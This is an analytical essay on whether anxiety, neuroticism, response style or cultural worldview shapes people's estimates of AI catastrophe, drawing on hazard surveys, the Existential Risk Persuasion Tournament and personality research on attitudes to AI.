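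- The first factor's share of the total variance is (1 + 9 × 0.3)/10, or 37%.
- The reliability of a person's average rating is (10 × 0.3)/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 0.81. This means that 81% of the variance in people's averages comes from what the hazards have in common.
- Each hazard's loading is the square root of 0.3, or 0.55, so the common factor accounts for 30% of the variance in any single hazard.

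The 37% is higher than the 30% because it is calculated from the ten ratings themselves, so it includes a little of the variation specific to each hazard. With 100 hazards, it would fall to 31%.

An average can be 81% reliable even when the factor behind it explains only 30% of each answer, because the peculiarities of individual answers largely cancel out. Someone who is unusually afraid of floods, for example, may be unusually calm about food poisoning. A researcher can therefore measure Anna's general level well and still be bad at guessing how she rates any one hazard.

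The same figures can be applied to the invented group from earlier, whose average p(doom) is 5%, with a standard deviation of 2 log-odds units. If p(doom) loads on the common factor as the other hazards do, people one standard deviation above average on the factor would give answers centred on about 14%, though about a third of these people would still answer below 3% or above 46%. For people one standard deviation more anxious than average, answers would be centred on only 6%.

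### Fourteen hazards in Finland

Common factors of roughly this strength appear in real surveys. Saal and Puustinen's *Measuring Subjective Risk Perception as a Latent Construct* analysed an autumn 2020 survey of 3,050 people in mainland Finland. Respondents rated how likely they were to experience each of 14 hazards, from 1 ("unlikely") to 4 ("likely"). The hazards ranged from leisure-time accidents to a war against Finland.

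A single factor accounted for 43.9% of the variance in the ratings. Violence had the highest loading, at 0.72, closely followed by fires and traffic accidents, and workplace accidents had the lowest, at 0.48. The squared loadings average 0.40, so the factor explains about 40% of the variance in ratings of a typical hazard. It explains 32% for war and 38% for a nuclear power disaster. People who thought being hurt on a skiing holiday was likely also tended to think being invaded was likely, though the two have very little to do with each other.

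Saal and Puustinen conclude that risk perception is a single construct, in which seeing one danger as probable makes others seem more probable. They also tested whether some respondents had simply favoured high answers. They fitted a second factor to capture this habit, which would raise all 14 ratings together. The factor raised some ratings and lowered others, so they ruled the habit out.

This test is weaker than it looks because a high answer meant more danger on all 14 questions. A habit of giving high answers would therefore raise every rating and be absorbed into the *first* factor. Detecting this habit would have required some questions on which a high answer meant safety.

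Saal and Puustinen also dismiss the second factor as a statistical artefact, perhaps too quickly. Fires (−0.42) and traffic accidents (−0.30) loaded negatively on it, while social polarisation (0.42) and hybrid threats (0.56), meaning hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and disinformation, loaded positively. That looks like a sensible distinction between accidents and threats to society. Two Finns with the same average rating could therefore have quite different worries, one about road accidents and the other about social breakdown. An AI catastrophe presumably has more in common with the threats to society.

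### AI concern and bad driving

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) used a survey that, unlike the Finnish one, asked about AI. It also asked about driving. The Pew Research Center surveyed a nationally representative panel of American adults in August 2024, and 5,255 of them answered all nine AI questions used in the study.

None of these nine questions mentioned extinction. Six measured concern about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and lost jobs. The other three covered whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions and whether regulation had gone far enough.

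Rafe and colleagues used latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, and settled on four groups. They then compared how the groups rated six driving hazards in their own communities. These ratings were not used to form the groups. A rating of 1 means a major problem and 3 means not a problem, so lower numbers show more concern.

| Group | Share of adults | Typical answer on the six AI problems | Phone use while driving | Speeding | Risk to cyclists and pedestrians |
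|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned | 1.19 | 1.38 | 1.54 |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned | 1.20 | 1.39 | 1.65 |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned | 1.39 | 1.55 | 1.74 |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, often little or no concern | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.79 |

People more concerned about AI also rated local driving hazards as worse. This pattern largely held for aggressive driving, drunk driving and driving under the influence of marijuana, although the Moderate Skeptics were slightly less worried about aggressive drivers than the AI Ambivalent were.

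The differences are small. The largest gap between Extreme Alarm and AI Ambivalent is 0.26, for phone use, equivalent to about one person in four moving their answer by one step. The two most concerned groups, who are *very* and *extremely* concerned about AI, hardly differ on phone use or speeding, and people with a high p(doom) would presumably be in these groups.

Some of the pattern could also come from how people use answer scales. Members of Extreme Alarm chose the top answer on nearly every AI problem, with probabilities from 74% for job loss to 94% for impersonation and misuse of personal information. Some may be deeply worried about all six problems, and others may just like to answer emphatically. Dividing respondents into four groups also left correlations unexplained in 26 of the 36 pairs of AI questions, and these fell into blocks of questions with similar answer formats. Rafe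 and colleagues regard this as normal for such data, but a habit of using the scale in a certain way would produce the same pattern.

The survey also asked whether AI or humans would drive better, and on this question the groups did not follow the same order. The Moderate Skeptics were the most inclined to favour human drivers, and the AI Ambivalent were the least. The Extreme Alarm group was in between, slightly more favourable to AI drivers than the Concerned Pragmatists.

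Rafe and colleagues attribute this to trust, saying that the Moderate Skeptics had the second-highest level of distrust in AI, but their own figures contradict that claim. Only 46% of Moderate Skeptics distrusted AI with important decisions, compared with 68% of Concerned Pragmatists and 79% of the Extreme Alarm group. Their other suggestion, that people in Extreme Alarm also think poorly of human drivers, is more convincing. Someone who rates every hazard high will rate both human and AI drivers as dangerous, so the tendency largely cancels out when they compare the two.

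### Estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People's concern about biased algorithms is a long way from p(doom). The XPT is closer, because its participants gave probabilities of extinction from several causes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, in four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of people like themselves, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
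3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, whose members again discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams and could revise once more.

At every stage, participants explained their reasoning in writing. Everyone estimated the risk of extinction and the risk of catastrophe from each of several sources, including AI and nuclear war, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Participants also answered at least some of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost.

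The organisers paid bonuses for accuracy on the shorter-run questions. Because nobody could collect a bonus for correctly predicting extinction, they asked participants to give their own forecasts of the long-run risks and also predict other people's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

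The announcement also reports that risk estimates were "highly correlated across topics". Participants who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons too. The announcement gives no coefficients, so "highly" could mean a correlation of 0.4, at which estimates for one hazard would predict 16% of the variance in another, or 0.8, at which they would predict 64%.

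The spread of the estimates gives a rough upper limit on the effect of a common tendency. For extinction caused by AI, the middle 90% of nonzero answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. For extinction caused by nuclear war, *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, gives a narrower range, from about seven in a million to 4%. In log-odds, the two ranges span about 13.3 and 8.7 units.

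Suppose a general tendency adds the same amount to a person's log-odds for every hazard, as disposition does in the four-part model, and is unrelated to whatever else affects their answers. Its variance then can't exceed the total variance of the nuclear estimates. If these ranges are a fair measure of spread, the tendency can account for at most (8.7/13.3)², or about 43%, of the variance in the AI estimates. The true share should be well below that, because it could reach 43% only if people's beliefs about nuclear war had no effect on their estimates of nuclear extinction. This limit doesn't hold, however, if the tendency has more influence where the evidence is thinner, which may well be the case for AI.

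Experts and superforecasters also differed as groups. The median nuclear expert put the probability of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.07%, a relative gap nearly as large as the one for AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, had wondered whether experts might just be more worried about everything. He describes evidence against this in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The two groups gave almost identical median answers, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids.

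As with the Swedish experts on nuclear waste, the gap between the groups seems to be about particular hazards. But individuals could still tend to rate all hazards high or low. Even on natural causes of extinction, where the two groups' median answers were similar, the 95th percentile of nonzero answers was about 66,000 times the 5th.

### Four explanations for a common factor

Ratings of different hazards could rise and fall together for several reasons, and each of them predicts something different.

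| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Temperament | High ratings for bad events of every kind, and a correlation with personality tests |
| Response style | High numbers on all questions, including those about harmless or pleasant events |
| Shared beliefs about institutions | High ratings for hazards that governments and companies have to control, but not for asteroids |
| Shared evidence | High ratings for hazards that affect each other, or that the person learned about in the same way |

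Response style can't be the whole explanation, because someone who simply liked high numbers would have used them for every kind of event and time span. The Hong Kong survey described earlier found that anxious people rated bad events, but not neutral ones, as more likely. In the XPT, Karger and colleagues found that people strongly concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

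This test might not rule out a narrower habit. When people think that something is extremely unlikely, some write 1% and others write 0.0001%. The difference would hardly matter for most short-run questions, but it would separate people on every question about extinction. The XPT answers on natural causes suggest that this happens. The 95th percentile answer was about a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, which is hard to reconcile with our species having survived for roughly 300,000 years. Participants who gave answers that high probably had no private evidence of danger from asteroids, and for many of them 1% may just have been the smallest number that felt natural.

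Shared evidence probably contributes to the correlations in the XPT. Karger points out that someone who expects rapid progress in AI may also expect it to make biological and nuclear risks worse, in which case a single belief raises three estimates. Experience can have a similar effect. Among the Finns, people employed in the emergency services scored 0.45 points higher on general risk perception than everyone else, on a scale about 5 points wide, and people who had encountered a fire, or were close to someone who had, scored 0.18 points higher. Both groups have presumably learned something real about how often things go wrong. However, the experiences and social characteristics in the final analysis together explained only 5.4% of the variance.

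Shared evidence is a poor explanation for the American results, because speeding on local roads is not evidence of whether AI will impersonate people. People who read a lot of alarming news might worry about both, but their choice of news would then be as much the common cause as the facts in it.

The organisers found no link between high estimates and better short-run forecasts. Such a link would be expected if people with high estimates knew more about the world. On the 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. These results are evidence against either side knowing more in general, but not against one side knowing more about long-run risks.

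Karger favours an explanation based on shared beliefs about institutions, or one close to it. He thinks participants differ in how fragile they believe the world to be. One of his examples is whether the Cold War came close to a nuclear catastrophe. Someone who thinks humanity survived it by luck has a reason to give high estimates for nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI alike.

A later project by the institute supports this. It brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned about it. Their median probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 0.1% and 25%, and eight weeks of reading and discussion barely reduced the gap. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would be developed but not widely deployed, because people coordinated to hold it back or the costs were prohibitive. The concerned group gave this a 4%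 chance.

Such beliefs can't explain the Finnish results so easily. If the common factor were mainly about whether institutions cope, breakdowns in the running of society (0.65) and war (0.56) should have had the highest loadings. But leisure-time accidents, which no government can do much about, loaded more strongly (0.70). For the XPT, it would be most useful to know whether people with high estimates for AI also gave high estimates for asteroids, because their views on regulation could hardly explain that correlation.

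Temperament fits the breadth of the Finnish and American patterns best, since it should affect ratings of car accidents and AI alike. But trait anxiety, the temperament psychologists have studied most, looks too weak to be the main cause. If it correlates at 0.1 with ratings of each public hazard, and each hazard loads on the common factor at 0.55, then it correlates with the factor at about 0.18 and explains about 3% of its variance. For dangers in a person's own life, where correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 are defensible, the same calculation with the average Finnish loading gives 10% to 23%, which still leaves most of the factor unexplained.

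General pessimism doesn't fit the institute's later project well either. The concerned group was more confident than the sceptics that people would be doing well in 2100 if humanity survived the arrival of powerful AI, whereas a general pessimist should be gloomy about that future too. The groups also gave similar probabilities for a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next 1,000 years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. They seem to have disagreed mostly about how fast things will happen. This evidence comes from only 22 people, chosen for their views on AI, so it can't show how temperament affects forecasts in a wider group.

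Karger says that it is impossible to tell from the XPT whether participants hold different beliefs about how the world's risks are connected or whether some are far too optimistic and others far too pessimistic. The two explanations could also be hard to separate in principle, because a gloomy person may find it easier to believe that institutions fail. A reader's comment under the tournament's announcement suggests giving every participant a personality test, which would be a partial remedy. The reader guesses that neuroticism works much like a strong prior belief that the world is dangerous.

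## Personality and views of AI catastrophe

Neurotic people tend to like AI slightly less than other people do. No published study appears to have measured both trait anxiety and a numerical estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity in the same people, so it is unknown whether anxious people think this outcome is more likely. Nearly all the research on personality and AI is about attitudes, which are a poor guide to someone's p(doom).

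### Liking, fearing and estimating

An attitude to AI is an overall evaluation of it as good or bad. A fear is an emotional reaction to something AI might do, and a probability is a numerical estimate of how likely that is. Survey reports often treat the three as interchangeable.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed AI researchers on how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as the worst answer. Respondents could choose that answer while thinking of a disaster well short of extinction, so the survey also included a direct question about the probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

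People's fear of AI can also differ from their attitudes toward it. *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 159 Americans about the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. It measured fear by asking how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "I fear for future generations if the technological singularity comes to reality". It measured attitudes by asking them to place AI between pairs of opposites such as "bad" and "good".

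Fear and favourable attitudes correlated at only −0.30, so fear accounted for 9% of the variance in attitudes. The average answer was above the midpoint on both scales, so the typical participant was a little afraid of the singularity but had a fairly favourable view of AI.

Fear of the singularity correlated more strongly, at 0.51, with expecting bad consequences. But one of those consequences was more loneliness, which a person can expect without thinking that anyone will die. Coelho and colleagues did not ask for probabilities. They also did not measure anxiety or neuroticism, so their study can't show whether anxious people fear the singularity more than others do.

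### Neuroticism and statements about doom

*P(doom) versus AI optimism* (2025), by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, is the study closest to the question. They surveyed 402 American adults in June 2023 and used "p(doom)" to refer to a set of statements about AI, so their p(doom) scores measure agreement with those statements rather than a probability. The statements included "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world" (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). Most participants disagreed with them. A commercial summary, OwnYourAI's *P(doom) Versus AI Optimism*, gives the average score as 3.40 out of 7, where 4 is neutral.

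Participants also took a ten-question personality test and answered questionnaires on loneliness, self-esteem and social skills. Neurotic people and lonely people had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Views were more favourable among agreeable people, people who enjoy using technology, and people with better social health (self-esteem, sociability and social competence). The abstract gives the direction of these associations but not their size. In a sample of 402, a correlation of 0.10 is statistically significant, so the association with neuroticism could be very small.

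Before the survey, Guingrich and Graziano had randomly assigned some participants to talk to a chatbot (ChatGPT, Replika or Anima) for at least ten minutes. According to OwnYourAI, this made no overall difference to their attitudes, though they were less interested in talking to a chatbot again. A change in their views about AI taking over the world would have been surprising, since ten minutes with a 2023 chatbot provides hardly any evidence either way.

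*How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second study that found the same association. Magnus Liebherr, Raian Ali and colleagues surveyed 281 people in Britain and 281 Arabs living in Gulf countries. In both groups, neurotic people saw AI as less beneficial and more concerning. Agreeableness predicted positive views only in Britain, while extraversion and conscientiousness did so only in the Gulf.

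However, Liebherr and colleagues measured how AI affects people's sense of their own well-being, by asking how often they felt positive emotions, meaning, accomplishment and the like when thinking about AI and its presence in society. Neurotic people have fewer good feelings about most things, so they might well have given similar answers about an unrelated topic, such as the tax system. Without a comparison to another topic, it is hard to know how much of the result is specific to AI.

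### Anxiety, praise and criticism

Krägeloh and three colleagues (2025) used answers from 604 American adults to develop the Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory, which scores positive and negative attitudes separately. One of its eight negative statements is "I am concerned that AI will harm humanity and society". Participants also reported their symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress over the past week, a measure closer to state anxiety than to trait anxiety.

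Anxious people agreed slightly more with criticisms of AI (a correlation of 0.12), and they also agreed more with praise of it (0.29). Age accounts for part of the difference, since younger participants were more anxious and viewed AI more favorably. The published correlations imply that, with age held constant, anxiety would correlate at about 0.21 with negative attitudes and 0.24 with positive ones.

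Krägeloh and colleagues suggest that distressed people may be more alert to both the good and the harm AI could do. A more mundane explanation is response style. Agreement raises the score on every scale, including the one for anxiety, so a person who tends to agree with questionnaire statements will score high on anxiety, enthusiasm about AI and worry about AI. Response style can't be the full explanation, because people who agreed with positive statements about AI tended to disagree with negative ones (a correlation of −0.29), but it could easily produce correlations of 0.2.

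The association with anxiety is also weak partly because Krägeloh and colleagues wanted to measure attitudes to AI separately from anxiety, and so kept strongly emotional language to a minimum. They criticise an older questionnaire for including the statement "I shiver with discomfort when I think about future uses of Artificial Intelligence". Anxious people will agree with that more often than calmer people who have the same views on AI. Studies that use such statements will tend to find a stronger association with anxiety or neuroticism, and the wording will account for some of it.

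### How neuroticism compares with other traits

Four studies report how favourable attitudes to AI correlate with neuroticism, agreeableness (being kind, cooperative and trusting) and openness (being curious and imaginative). Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, surveyed American online workers. Talik (2026), in *The mediating role of positive orientation*, used a sample of Polish adults chosen to resemble the population. *GAAIS-J* (2025) measured attitudes to generative AI in Japan, and *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (2026) measured attitudes to AI in general among students in China.

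| Sample | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Openness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 298 American online workers | −0.07 | 0.22 | 0.14 | Stein and colleagues |
| 922 Polish adults | −0.11 | −0.03 | 0.06 | Talik |
| Japanese respondents | −0.17 | 0.21 | 0.30 | *GAAIS-J* |
| 253 Chinese medical students | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.37 | *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence* |

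The simple average correlations are −0.10 for neuroticism, 0.15 for agreeableness and 0.22 for openness. Neuroticism would account for about 1% of the variance in attitudes, and openness for about 5%. The neuroticism correlation is about the same size as the 0.1 that seemed reasonable for trait anxiety and public hazards in general.

Short personality tests probably understate the effect slightly. Talik's test had only two questions per trait, and some trait scales in its Polish version have reliabilities as low as 0.45. Even if the neuroticism scale were that unreliable, correcting for it would strengthen the Polish correlation only from −0.11 to about −0.17.

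Studies disagree about neuroticism partly because they adjust for different things. Stein and colleagues had predicted that neurotic people would dislike AI, but found no significant association. The coefficient became slightly positive when they adjusted for the other traits. Neurotic people in their sample were much less agreeable than others (−0.53), and agreeableness predicted attitudes. A tendency to believe in conspiracies also predicted attitudes (standardised coefficient −0.22). Stein and colleagues think both results reflect trust. On this account, many people who dislike AI distrust the companies and governments behind it and need not be especially nervous.

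Talik's results suggest that general pessimism may matter more than neuroticism. He measured "positive orientation", which combines optimism, self-esteem and satisfaction with life, and found that it correlated at 0.15 with favourable attitudes to AI. Adjusting for it halved the coefficient for neuroticism, from −0.35 to −0.17, and the remaining association was not statistically significant. Talik concludes that positive orientation completely accounts for the association with neuroticism, but this goes too far, since half of the coefficient remained. Still, it seems that an estimate from a study of neuroticism alone would include some of the effect of pessimism.

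Results for *negative* attitudes are harder to compare because researchers don't all score them in the same direction. Among the Japanese respondents, neurotic people had more negative attitudes (0.14) and agreeable people had fewer (−0.22). The Chinese medical students seem to show the reverse, with correlations of −0.26 for neuroticism and 0.33 for agreeableness. A high score on the students' "negative" scale probably means *fewer* objections to AI, though the students may really be different. Openness also correlated positively with this scale, as it did with favourable attitudes. Findings on agreeableness do conflict, however, as *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that agreeable students viewed AI more negatively.

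Familiarity with technology seems to matter at least as much as neuroticism. Liebherr and Ali had expected personality to be the main predictor of people's views, but Dolan reports that self-rated skill with AI predicted them equally well. In the singularity study, people who used AI more had more favourable attitudes towards it (0.23). Using AI may make people like it, or people who like it may use it more.

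In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Among the public, people who are more familiar with AI tend to like it more. These findings are compatible because being familiar with AI is different from knowing the arguments about its dangers, and someone can enjoy using AI every day and still think it may kill everyone.

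### Why dislike is not a probability

A simple model treats a person's attitude to AI as a sum over its possible effects, with the likelihood of each effect multiplied by how good or bad the person thinks it would be. Extinction is one of these effects, along with better medicine, lost jobs and more customer-service chatbots. A neurotic person might dislike AI for reasons other than extinction. For example, *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* (2026) found that neurotic Chinese medical students were more concerned about data privacy and security.

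Neuroticism could also change how bad an outcome seems without changing how likely it seems. Suppose two colleagues both put the probability of extinction at 5%. One lies awake thinking about it and strongly agrees with the survey statement that she worries about AI taking over the world. The other sleeps well and disagrees. Their answers to the attitude survey would differ greatly even though their probability estimates are the same.

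Statements that begin "I worry" make this problem worse. Neurotic people worry about most things, so it is unsurprising that they also worry about AI.

The correlation between neuroticism and stated extinction probability can't be inferred from how each correlates with dislike of AI. If neuroticism correlates at 0.15 with disliking AI, and disliking AI correlates at 0.5 with stated log-odds of extinction, then neuroticism and log-odds could correlate at anything from −0.78 to 0.93. If neuroticism affected the estimate only through dislike of AI, the correlation would be 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.075. In the invented group used earlier, with an average answer of 5%, people one standard deviation above average in neuroticism would then give answers centred on just under 6%.

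People can also think a catastrophe is likely without dreading it. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* (2026) reports on research led by Matthew Billet, in which nearly a third of 1,409 Americans said the world would end within their lifetime. According to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, the questionnaire also covered whether people think the end will ultimately be good or bad. Someone who looks forward to the end could give it a very high probability and feel calm. These beliefs are about the end of the world in general, so they aren't estimates of AI risk.

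Research on optimists has the same weakness. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* describes a measure of "AI pessimism aversion", an overly hopeful view of AI that neglects its dangers. Among 543 people, it overlapped strongly with single questions about whether they viewed AI positively or negatively. The measure may therefore capture little more than how much people like AI, which they can do for good reasons.

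### A study that would answer the question

Researchers have collected thousands of extinction probabilities from AI experts, and personality scores from thousands of members of the public. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study relating trait anxiety to stated extinction probabilities, among either experts or the public.

A study of whether trait anxiety predicts catastrophe estimates wouldn't be difficult. Participants would complete the full twenty-question trait scale of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, along with tests of neuroticism and dispositional pessimism, so that the analysis could distinguish the three traits. A few weeks later, they would estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The delay would keep thoughts of extinction from affecting their answers about anxiety. The form would have to accept answers such as "1 in 100,000", since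 a list of round percentages would hide most of the differences among sceptics.

Three additions would make the results easier to interpret:

- Separate questions about how much participants like AI and how much it frightens them. If anxiety predicted fear but not the probability, most of the existing findings would turn out to have little bearing on p(doom).
- Probabilities for some good outcomes, such as AI curing most cancers by 2100. Participants who give high numbers for these as well may just favour high numbers, or may expect AI to become very powerful.
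- Separate estimates of whether anyone will build an AI system capable of causing extinction, and of what would happen if they did, to test whether the spider results carry over.

The study would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, or about 190 people for a correlation of 0.2. Giving personality tests to the 29 AI experts in the XPT would have been little use, because a study that small can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Larger groups of people who have thought about AI risk exist. *EA survey personality traits in the EA community* had about 1,600 participants from the effective altruism movement, many of whose members care about the subject.

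This design would still leave open whether anxiety raises estimates or high estimates make people anxious. A better test would start before people had thought much about AI risk. Researchers could measure trait anxiety in computer science students at the start of a compulsory course that covers AI risk, then ask them how likely they think catastrophe is before and after the relevant lectures. If anxious students raised their estimates more than calm ones after the same lectures, anxiety would probably be affecting how they read the evidence. If the students with the largest increases later became more anxious, that would suggest that raising their estimates had made them anxious.

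Finding no correlation would also be informative. With 780 people, a correlation of exactly zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.07, which would rule out even the small effect expected from research on other public hazards.

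## Cultural worldview as a rival explanation

Temperament may explain why one person is more fearful than another, but it doesn't explain why some people worry about chemical plants and hardly think about burglars, while others do the reverse. In their 1982 book *Risk and Culture*, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed that people fear whatever threatens the kind of society they want. This idea is known as the cultural theory of risk. If it is right, two equally calm people could disagree about AI because their social and political values differ.

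### Four worldviews and their fears

Douglas described ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is the extent to which people belong to close-knit groups whose decisions bind them. "Grid" is the extent to which rank, age, sex or office determines what each person may do. Combining high or low group with high or low grid gives four worldviews.

Wildavsky's doctoral student Karl Dake was the first to measure these worldviews. He built scales for three of them using statements from opinion surveys that had been designed for other purposes and given to residents of San Francisco and Oakland. He later added a scale for fatalism. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, by the law professor Dan Kahan, reproduces the items. The fears in the table follow *Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks* (Marris, Langford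 and O'Riordan, 1996).

| Worldview | Group | Grid | Expected fears | One of Dake's items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | High | Low | Industrial pollution, nuclear power, irreversible global disasters | "Racial injustice is a very serious problem in society today." |
| Hierarchist | High | High | Crime and other threats to social order | "There is very little discipline in today's youth." |
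| Individualist | Low | Low | Regulation, economic trouble, war | "The 'welfare state' tends to destroy individual initiative." |
| Fatalist | Low | High | No clear prediction | "Cooperating with others rarely works." |

The predictions assume that calling something dangerous is also a way to get it restricted and to blame the people who do it. Suppose campaigners say a factory is poisoning a river. Egalitarians already resent large companies for concentrating wealth and power, so they readily believe it. Individualists expect the claim to lead to more regulation of business, so they look for reasons to doubt it. Hierarchists hear it as an accusation against the officials who licensed the factory. They are much quicker to believe that crime is out of control, because crime defies the rules that hold their kind of society together. Fatalists think disasters are a matter of luck, so no particular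 danger stands out to them.

Later theorists added a matching belief about nature to each worldview. Egalitarians think nature is fragile, and individualists think it recovers from almost anything. Hierarchists think it is safe within limits that experts can identify, and fatalists think it is unpredictable.

### The crossed-pattern test

If temperament drives risk ratings, a fearful person should rate every hazard higher than a calm person does. If worldview drives them, egalitarians should rate industrial hazards higher than hierarchists do, but threats to social order lower.

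The invented ratings below, from 0 to 10, show both patterns. In the temperament columns, Nadia is fearful and Tom is calm. In the worldview columns, Nadia is an egalitarian and Tom is a hierarchist.

| Hazard | Temperament: Nadia | Temperament: Tom | Worldview: Nadia | Worldview: Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory pollution | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Nuclear waste | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Street crime | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
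| Illegal drugs | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Average of all four | 7.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Industrial average minus disorder average | 0 | 0 | +4 | −4 |

Temperament affects a person's average rating, while worldview affects the difference between their ratings of the two kinds of hazard. A survey limited to factories and nuclear waste could not separate these effects, because Nadia gives higher ratings than Tom in both cases.

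The two patterns can occur together. A fearful egalitarian might rate the hazards 9, 9, 6 and 6, for an average of 7.5 and a difference of 3. So evidence for one explanation doesn't necessarily count against the other. But a purely crossed effect cancels out in the average, so worldview is a poor explanation for why some people rate all hazards high or low. It better explains why someone's rating of one hazard is out of line with their other ratings.

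### Green activists and Scout leaders

Dake's results broadly fit the theory. Egalitarians rated technological and environmental risks higher, hierarchists were more worried about social deviance, and individualists were more worried about economic trouble. The correlations between worldviews and concerns were not very high, though, and his hierarchy and individualism scales correlated with each other at 0.54, so they partly measured the same thing.

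Marris and colleagues ran a fuller test in Norwich, England. They interviewed 131 residents about 13 hazards, from sunbathing to terrorism, and asked how risky each one was, how many people it killed, how many it injured, how much it harmed things other than people, and how acceptable the risk was. They had made 25 predictions beforehand and counted 18 as confirmed.

That count is generous because a prediction passed if the expected correlation was significant for any one of the five questions. The correlation between hierarchy and fear of mugging, a textbook case for the theory, was only 0.09 when people rated how risky mugging was. It reached 0.28 only on the question about harm to things other than people, which is odd because mugging mainly harms people.

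Still, chance alone can't easily explain the results. Of 260 correlations between worldviews and ratings, 77 were statistically significant. Marris and colleagues say 13 would be expected by chance, but they used a one-tailed 5% test and counted correlations in both directions, so 26 is a fairer figure. The largest correlation was 0.34, so a worldview explained at most about 11% of the variance in any rating.

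Egalitarians found all 13 hazards less acceptable than other people did, including accidents in the home (0.20) and alcoholic drinks (0.24). They may think society should protect people from more things, or the egalitarian scale may partly measure general risk sensitivity.

Marris and colleagues found the clearest crossover in ratings in a second sample, which they chose by membership of organisations. It included 28 radical environmentalists from a local network called the Greenhouse and 23 adults who ran Scout groups. The environmentalists scored high on egalitarianism, and the Scout leaders leaned towards hierarchy. A difference in general fearfulness can't explain why the environmentalists gave higher ratings to nuclear power, ozone depletion and car driving while the Scout leaders gave higher ratings to mugging and home accidents.

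However, these were small groups at opposite ends of local opinion, and most people belong to neither. Only 14% of the Norwich residents scored above the midpoint on exactly one worldview scale. The third organisation, a Chamber of Commerce, should have supplied individualists, but its 19 members had no distinctive worldview. Many had started businesses because they had lost a job or couldn't find one.

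### Sjöberg's objection

Sjöberg, whose low estimates of how much cultural theory explains are discussed above, thought that Dake's scales should be tested fairly in the United States, where they were developed. *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 1998) reports a study in which 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California, answered Dake's original items. They also judged the seriousness of 36 problems in society and the size of 51 technological and environmental risks.

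The judgements of society's problems crossed again:

| Problem | Egalitarianism | Individualism | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial injustice | 0.59 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| Restriction of civil liberties | 0.43 | −0.33 | −0.29 |
| Dangers associated with technology | 0.36 | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| Strikes and boycotts | −0.12 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Foreign attack on the U.S. | −0.15 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The highest correlation is partly circular, because Dake's egalitarianism items include "Racial injustice is a very serious problem," and the survey then asked the same people how serious a problem racial injustice was.

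Hierarchists and individualists worried about nearly the same things, and egalitarians about the opposite things, so the table also doesn't show three separate worldviews. A questionnaire on liberal and conservative policies produced almost the same pattern of correlations as the egalitarian scale. Sjöberg argues convincingly that Dake's scales are a variation on ordinary political attitudes.

Sjöberg's main objection is that the scales explain little. Together they accounted for 9.3% of the variance in how serious people thought a problem was, on average, and 3.4% of the variance in how large they thought a risk was. With 141 people, three sets of random numbers would explain about 2%, so unless his figures already allow for this, 3.4% is barely better than chance. A combination of trust, dissatisfaction with everyday life and general sensitivity explained 35.7% and 47.9%, respectively.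 Most of this came from general sensitivity.

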